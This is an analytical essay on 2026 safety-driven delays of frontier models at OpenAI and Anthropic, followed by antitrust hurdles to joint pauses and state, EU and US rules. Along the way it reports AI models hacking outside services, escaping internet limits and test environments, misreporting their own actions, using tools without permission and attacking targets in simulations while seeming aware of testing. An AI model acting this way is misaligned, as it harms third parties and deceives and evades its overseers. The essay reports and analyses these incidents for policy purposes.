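The first of two problems that slowed OpenAI that summer was the July incident, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.

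Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it, so the weakness was in the laboratory. The two-week pause gave engineers time to fix it, and smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls.

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model, and it announced this the next day. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. The company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra is therefore the best evidence that a written threshold can delay a frontier model.

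Axios suggested it might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. It may be the first case of slowed development, but Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos Preview four months earlier.

On 18 August OpenAI said that many jobs involving Astra or other cyber models were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It was moving safety and alignment research first. A pause organised this way can slow work on new abilities more than work on safeguards, which delaying the whole project would not do.

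The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold too. It was meant for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not necessarily delay the version that OpenAI was about to sell. The run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still paused on 1 September.

On that day OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold, and it released the model two days later, on 3 September. OpenAI had already been treating Astra as possibly Critical for almost four weeks.

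The delay after the 7 August announcement was at most 27 days. It was probably shorter, since OpenAI would have spent some of that time on ordinary testing. The exact length can't be measured because OpenAI never published an earlier release date. The July pause may have added as much as two weeks.

OpenAI released Astra with limits on cybersecurity work. It gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced abilities, and planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts it considered higher risk got a stricter model that refused more kinds of requests.

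The safeguards also inconvenienced ordinary customers. If the monitoring system stopped a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the customer might have to review the action before the task could continue. If a business was using Astra through its own software, the interruption ended the task. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long run, and planned to reduce them.

The restriction also suited OpenAI's commercial plans. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The vetted testers were presumably potential customers. OpenAI could therefore limit the danger while still showing them the model, so the restriction is weaker evidence of sacrifice than the delay.

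### The halt of 20 September

Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI stopped work again because a model in training had got past its limits on internet access. The halt covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It was broader than the July pause, which applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for release.

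The halt lasted until 1 October. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use under tighter security (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

The danger that led to this halt came from a failed safeguard, not a new ability, and a capability threshold cannot trigger a pause of that kind. OpenAI's models had been just as capable on 19 September, when the company had more confidence in its containment. Its September guidelines for safety cases do cover such failures, but the company was still putting them into practice.

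The halt had little visible effect on customers. In the week after it began, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two more models in the same family as Astra. OpenAI had presumably finished training them before the halt.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with the halt still in force, OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the model was due in October and that OpenAI could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. It was supposed to carry out longer tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help.

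According to 吕, GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse on two important tests. One checked whether it told the truth about what it had done. In the other, it sometimes continued without clear permission and tried to use outside tools or services, even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

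Customers would have paid partly for the model's persistence. An assistant that keeps trying when a program crashes is more useful than one that gives up, but the same habit is dangerous when the obstacle is a security rule. The company could not fix the fault by removing a single dangerous skill, as it might remove knowledge of a particular weapon.

Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Gangwar called it a cancellation. Both descriptions fit, because OpenAI dropped this version but said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). OpenAI lost a launch and some of the training it had done on top of that base model.

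OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. GPT-6.1 would have appeared in October, so customers got the next version of Astra 17 to 47 days later than planned.

Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI withheld its model, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. Sonnet and Haiku are smaller models that only partly compete with GPT-6.2 Astra, so Fable was probably the more serious threat, and OpenAI released Astra eight days after it. Jackson reported that some of OpenAI's users were promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI faced a commercial risk, but the public record doesn't show how many customers left or whether they came back.

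Meanwhile GPT-6 Astra remained on sale with related faults. On 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model on the basis of other tests. Withholding GPT-6.1 kept a worse model from customers but did not show that Astra was safe.

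### What Anthropic disclosed in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had held models back several times. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

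The pause in general releases closely resembles a deployment gate, because the company had models to launch but its safeguards weren't ready. But Amodei didn't cite a threshold, name the models or give dates, so outsiders can't tell how long customers waited or whether Fable 5.2 was affected.

He was more specific about the next model, saying that Anthropic had delayed its pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure its weights and improve its alignment. The delay didn't follow any incident, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's policy did not name any situation that required such a delay, but the company had said since April that it might also pause in cases, like this one, that the policy does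 not list.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's argument that six weeks is a substantial delay because the gap between leading American companies is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead. The same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese rival.

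Ortutay also judges the delay against Anthropic's rate of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks in late 2025.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is continuing smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the six lost weeks. If those projects recovered two weeks, for example, the next model would arrive four weeks later than it would have without the delay.

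But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, having already moved dozens from the same teams in recent months. A later launch date doesn't reflect this sacrifice. These employees will presumably produce fewer new model abilities while they stay in these roles, and moving them back is harder than changing a date on a training schedule.

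Under another new rule, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research into making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei recommends that a future law require more than 60 days. The shorter voluntary period fits his view that one company can make some sacrifices alone but should not fall far behind.

Mowshowitz would admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it took a long, costly pause, and the pretraining delay is the first serious candidate. Whether it qualifies depends on how late the next model arrives and what rivals have released by then. Nobody could know either in early December.

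### Delays for ordinary reasons

Companies also miss dates because a model is disappointing or they lack the computers to train it. *The Information* reported in December 2023 that Google had postponed launch events for Gemini because the model did not reliably handle some non-English requests. Google announced Gemini a few days later but did not release the largest version until February. In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, about seven weeks after Elon Musk's end-of-2024 target, while still expanding the data centre where it trained the model.

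These delays are a useful comparison for the safety holds, though they aren't evidence of restraint. Google, Meta and xAI had strong commercial reasons to launch on time, yet their delays were at least as long as most of the safety holds of 2026, and all three continued to develop frontier models. A six-week wait may hurt a company, but the industry has long accepted waits of that length when a model performed badly.

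### What caused the holds

The table has thirteen holds, not counting Opus 4 and the ordinary delays. A written threshold clearly required two of them, both concerning Astra. OpenAI gave both the July incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for a third, the hold on its largest training run. Three more followed misbehaviour or a security failure by OpenAI's models, and export controls caused one. The other six were management decisions.

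The count is rough, because all of OpenAI's August measures could reasonably be treated as one hold, or Anthropic's launches divided into several. But on any reasonable count, a threshold clearly delayed at most one model. The evidence that companies sometimes accept delays in a competitive market is much stronger than the evidence that thresholds cause them.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to classify. Capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do, but OpenAI withheld this model because of what it tended to do. OpenAI does link the two, since it says a model with Critical cyber abilities needs a very high standard of alignment. A model that ignores its instructions could do severe damage if it can also break into well-protected systems. OpenAI's framework may therefore have influenced the decision indirectly, but in public the company cited its own safety bar and not a threshold.

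Under a written rule, outsiders know roughly what will delay the next model, even if they disagree about the tests, whereas under a private standard they learn about the decision afterwards, and different managers might have decided the other way. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, made this complaint about the temporary slowdowns to Fortune (2026) in early September. He called them a good first step but wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the leading companies, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

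One advantage of discretion is that a company can respond to a danger nobody foresaw when it wrote the rules, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1. If the two companies had acted only when a threshold required it, they might have released both models to every customer.

### Delays compared with the pace of releases

In the autumn of 2026, notable launches by OpenAI and Anthropic came 5 to 38 days apart. OpenAI's training pauses of 14 and 11 days and Astra's wait of at most 27 days were all shorter than the longest gap. A rival could launch something during any of these delays, but was unlikely to launch several models of the same class.

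GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception. In the 50 days between its cancellation and the release of GPT-6.2, Anthropic launched new models three times. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November but released no new version of its leading general model. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Under the original plan, customers would have waited at most 58 days for an update.

Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least 42 days happens to equal the time between its launches of Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Rojas describes rapid releases that autumn, with Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable and Mythos in November. The delay therefore sets Anthropic back by roughly one launch interval, although a newly pretrained model is a bigger step than most of those releases.

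RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount because of its own safety problems. The known dates suggest a slightly shorter delay. The two training pauses total 25 days, and OpenAI's largest run was delayed for longer than the first pause. If both companies lost about a month, neither will have lost much ground to the other. Each may have found it easier to wait because the other was also slowing down, though they do not appear to have agreed to do so.

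The safety holds of 2026 with published end dates all lasted less than two months, except the one on Mythos Preview, which stayed with a limited group for about two months until its successors arrived. All were far shorter than the eight months that the laboratory trial of biological help took from start to publication. Anthropic held back its first Claude for about a year, but it had no customers to lose then. There is no evidence in the record that a company would keep a finished, profitable model off the market for half a year while several rivals sold comparable ones.

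### Hidden holds and public restraint

Outsiders know about most of these holds only because a company chose to disclose them. They could not have inferred from Anthropic's public launches that it had paused general releases, because it had never announced dates for the models it held back. Other companies may have held models back without saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models than the ones they sell, but this doesn't prove restraint, because a company may keep a model internal when it is unfinished or too expensive to run.

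Launches that went ahead despite doubts are even harder to identify. A company has reason to publicise a model it withheld, and little reason to disclose that it released one its researchers wanted to withhold. Jackson points out that OpenAI appears to have waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. If a company can be that slow to tell the victims of an incident, the public shouldn't expect a full list of disputed launches. So we can't calculate how often a worrying test result leads to a delay.

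The announcements also bring publicity. Jackson expected critics to say that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 to excite investors and the public, because a model that seems too dangerous to sell also seems powerful. He gave two reasons to doubt this: many people who work on AI sincerely believe in the dangers, and there were signs that investors were reacting badly to news about safety problems. Losing a major launch the day before a developer conference also seems unlikely to attract customers.

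Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, 11 days after the company's stock market debut. New stocks can be especially volatile, so the delay may have had nothing to do with the rise, but there is no sign that investors punished Anthropic for waiting. If investors regard caution as a mark of quality, companies have more room to be cautious, but they can also gain from exaggerating their caution.

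Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its chips for their later training anyway. In that case, Anthropic would be presenting the January date as a sacrifice when it was part of a normal cycle. Amodei says that Anthropic moved the start from November, and a third commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose such an obvious deception. The risk of exposure gives some protection against a false claim, but less against a true one that exaggerates the sacrifice. Checking how far the delay set Anthropic back would require its earlier training plan and its records of chip use.

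Even a real pause in training may not delay a release. The six-week pause Amodei described applies to pretraining a model that doesn't exist yet, and he gave no length for the pause in general releases. CyberScoop conflated the two, reporting that Anthropic had given itself six more weeks before publicly releasing its latest model. Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, stayed on sale throughout.

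Pausing training can do more for safety than delaying a launch, because the defences improve before the dangerous model exists. But customers, regulators and rivals who want to know whether Anthropic will hold back a finished product have to look at the paused launches, and Amodei gave no names or dates for those.

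## Whether rivals and governments can make delay common

Nearly every hold in 2026 applied only to the company that chose it. A common rule would make rivals wait too, so a careful company would have less to lose. Companies could agree on one, or governments could impose it. Either way, someone has to set the threshold and someone has to check which models have crossed it. The rule will work only if companies are worse off breaking it than obeying it, and if developers outside it can't offer the same dangerous abilities.

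### What the companies have proposed

Amodei's September plan for slowing AI has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Third, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify their compliance.

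Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models have many of the faults that researchers need to study. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably, according to Karpf.

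Agreeing that AI should advance more slowly is easier than agreeing on where to stop. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman suggested that all frontier companies accept limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

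They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in November.

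Any company could run this calculation on the same text with little compute, so perplexity is much easier to compare than the judgements behind today's thresholds. The companies would need text that none of them had trained on, and a common unit, because their models divide text into different tokens. A harder problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies now get much of their progress this way, so a model could stay within a perplexity limit and still become far more dangerous. Altman and Brockman partly allow for this by tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

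As Constantin notes, they don't say where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

### Outside evaluators as a way to catch cheating

Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but not what it is training. A company could keep to an agreed release date while building its next model at full speed. It could also promise not to use a new model for AI research, then start using it at once. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in companies, with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

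Suppose several companies agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model to speed up their research. An evaluator who could see what was running on a company's chips might notice on day 10 that the model was already writing research code. If rivals learned of the breach within a week, the company would have gained little by cheating. Companies would find such an agreement much easier to keep than one where a breach could stay hidden for several releases.

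This works only if every company in the agreement has evaluators with similar access. Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, and Amodei wants governments to require the other companies to do the same. He adds that the Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed at the White House in September, recommends similar steps across the industry.

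Evaluators would probably find a large hidden training run more easily than a small experiment, because a large run needs many chips and staff. They would need a way to tell rivals about a breach without revealing the company's secrets. A short statement of whether the company stayed within the agreed limits might be enough. But unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, a company in a voluntary arrangement can end it if it dislikes what the evaluators find.

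### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

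Safety may not be an adequate defence even if a court weighs the benefits. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected that defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider that it could spend years in court and owe damages of three times the loss.

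The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that amounts to a shared gate:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and develop protections.
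5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but any of them can carry on. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, although a failed test at one company would still hold back another company's product. Firm commitments, notifications, checks and penalties all make a pause more likely to work, but a plaintiff could use each of them to prove an agreement exists.

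Less than three months after Felstead's article, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. They rely on public statements and press reports and have no leaked documents. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

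The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. To win, they will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Showing that the companies talked about safety or separately made similar decisions won't be enough. Even if the plaintiffs lose, executives have learned that a public offer to slow down if others do the same can be used as evidence against them.

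Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but officials saw a larger request. AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration meant an attempt to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

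In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) backed a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Guidance from regulators would be a more modest alternative. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, but thinks it would help if the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explained when a joint pause could be judged on its benefits and harms. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether joint safety work already fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance. The lawyer Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for such work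 than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Guidance would probably be enough for modest cooperation, such as sharing information about jailbreaks or agreeing on how to run a test, but it offers less protection for a joint pause. Federal regulators can say they won't sue, but they can't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing, and customers brought the September case. An exemption could block those lawsuits too, but if Congress wrote it too broadly, companies could use it to agree on prices or shut out a rival.

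Felstead argues that a law requiring the pause would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. Companies can also ask for such a law together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government.

### What the laws require

None of the three American state laws sets a gate of its own. The European Union has gone further:

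| Law | Does it require a gate? | Who checks? | Can an authority block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, a company must publish and follow its own framework | State attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, as in California | State officials | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, as in California | Independent auditors, from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In part, because companies that sign the code must find the risk acceptable before going ahead | European Commission | Yes |

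California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to describe in a framework how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore still remove a commitment to hold back models at a capability threshold, but it breaks the law if it leaves the commitment in its framework and ignores it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

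A $1 million fine is very little compared with the cost of a delay. For the company in the earlier example, with sales of $1 billion a week, the extra sales from a new model would cover that fine in less than four hours. The maximum European fine, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would be about $1.6 billion. That is roughly four times the extra sales the company would lose in an eight-week delay, but only about half its total loss if customers accounting for 5 per cent of its sales also left for a year.

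New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California allows 15 days. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The legislature originally passed a stricter version that would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that prohibition in later amendments.

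Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit can show whether a company followed its framework, but the company may still have written a weak one.

In Europe, a company that signs the code of practice decides what level of risk is acceptable, but the Commission can challenge that decision. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models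 also cover open-weight models if they are powerful enough.

The Commission may soon test these powers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on the 4th. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, Europe can block a release but has little power over a dangerous model that a company is still testing.

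OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so these laws have led OpenAI to plan for smaller disasters too. But OpenAI still defines the risk tiers, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and writes the justification.

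### Plans in Washington

In mid-2026 the US government used export controls, not a safety law, to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By August the White House also had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). If officials could refuse a release, the plan would let them hold back models from every company it covered. But Congress had not written such a power into law by early December, and the administration's main agreement with the companies that autumn was voluntary.

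President Trump and six AI companies signed that agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies at the meeting were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

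In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke the Accord might still anger an administration that controls export licences and federal contracts. That could be expensive, but nobody can tell in advance which breaches the president would punish.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July that would test frontier models across the industry. Siegler wrote in August that other AI leaders had endorsed the idea. Companies could set up such a body without waiting for Congress, and a common test would make it harder for each company to interpret results in its own favour. The body would still need some power over a company that released a model after it failed the test. When Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits in November,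 they did not name this body or any other to enforce them.

Amodei had described a fuller system in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A qualified third party would have to test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a release if it found the risks unacceptable. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government licensed and inspected.

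This would be a deployment gate with legal force, and it answers all four practical questions at least in outline. It would also give officials a great deal of power. Amodei would limit that power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Those protections matter because an administration in a dispute with his company, Anthropic, might be tempted to find a rival's model safe and Anthropic's unsafe. The president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military contracts.

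In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules, including common tests, independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. In the meantime, OpenAI supports the California, New York and Illinois laws. Lehane hopes that other states will adopt similar rules and that Congress will then turn them into a national standard.

The companies disagree with some legislators about whether a federal law should replace state laws. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they obeyed the safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety, because the incentives don't match the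 danger. For example, a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, while a pandemic could cost the world far more.

Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, and President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January and might pass a bill, but the White House might oppose it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic.

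### Developers outside the rules

An American gate would not stop Chinese companies from developing or releasing models elsewhere. This matters more if American companies slow their training, because they would give up part of their technical lead. If they delay only their releases, they lose sales but can keep working on the next model.

Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. He welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't commit either to holding back a model. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That seems right for a delay of a few months, but the argument weakens as the lead shrinks.

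Open-weight models create a different gap, because a law can regulate their release but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Lehane doesn't want frontier safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name". He argues that most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. But he also expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available.

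If he is right, holding back closed models delays the danger but does not prevent it permanently. Suppose open-weight developers take nine months to match a closed model that can break into hospital computers. If the closed model's developer delayed release by two months, it could finish the safeguards while attackers had no equivalent model. Defenders could then use the protected model for the remaining seven months to find and repair flaws. Lehane calls such a period a "defenders window", a term he takes from Brockman. When it ends, hospitals that have not made the repairs are exposed, however careful the first company was.

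Most proposals deliberately exempt smaller companies. OpenAI wants federal rules to cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and the New York law uses revenue to decide which developers have the main duties. These limits save start-ups from paying for tests that their models don't need. But a small company may later reach the same abilities with less computing power. If the computing power needed for an ability falls to a third each year, a developer can match a model two years later with a ninth of the original computing power. A fixed computing threshold would then miss the later model even if it were just as dangerous. The capability-based rules that Lehane prefers would avoid this, but someone would then have to test small developers' models too.

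### Do common gates protect the leaders?

Companies that are already ahead have an obvious interest in slowing everyone else, and they can afford lawyers, evaluators and months of testing that a new competitor cannot. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* therefore cautions readers about calls for aggressive regulation from someone with as much at stake as Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock market debut even though he was very worried about AI.

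Lehane replies that the present system already concentrates power, because a few labs largely write their own rules. He thinks public standards and independent checks would reduce that power. Altman and Brockman, writing for OpenAI, also argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent any one group from gaining too much control. They have to reconcile their case for competition with limits that would apply to every frontier company.

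The objection that coordinated delay protects the leading companies is strongest against a private agreement. If those companies all slow down equally, they keep their positions, and each has less reason to fear losing customers to another. They could also choose a test that suits their own models. A law that applies only to the largest developers burdens start-ups less, and officials can be made to explain it in public. But it can still protect the leaders if a start-up has to pay the full cost of complying as soon as it reaches the frontier. Governments could reduce that cost by paying for the tests or letting several organisations run them.

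A rule that makes people safer can also benefit a company, so legislators should ask whether a different rule would give the same protection with less harm to competition.

### Can the rules arrive in time?

Amodei said in June that early government action was at least a year behind AI, and the dates of the state laws support this. The first Illinois audits can't begin until 2028. If a company releases a model every 38 days, the longer of the autumn's two release gaps, it will release about ten more before then.

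Governments had a reason to wait before passing detailed laws. Amodei says Anthropic favoured transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have required useless tests and missed the real problems. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. A law can leave the details to an agency that updates its tests every few months, but the agency still needs qualified staff, access to the models and the authority to act before a launch.

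### How medicines reach the market

Drug regulation is one example of required approval before sale. A manufacturer tests a drug and may not market it until a regulator has examined the evidence and approved it. Foreign competitors must pass the same review to sell in that country. A company waiting for approval can still lose to a competitor whose drug is already approved, but not to one that skips the review.

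AI models are released much faster than drugs are approved. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and at that rate 34 to 39 versions would appear during one drug's review. A drug also remains the same substance for decades, and a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. A review of seven and a half years takes up less than 40 per cent of that period. The same share of 75 days would be about four weeks, close to the 27 days between OpenAI's announcement about Astra and its release.

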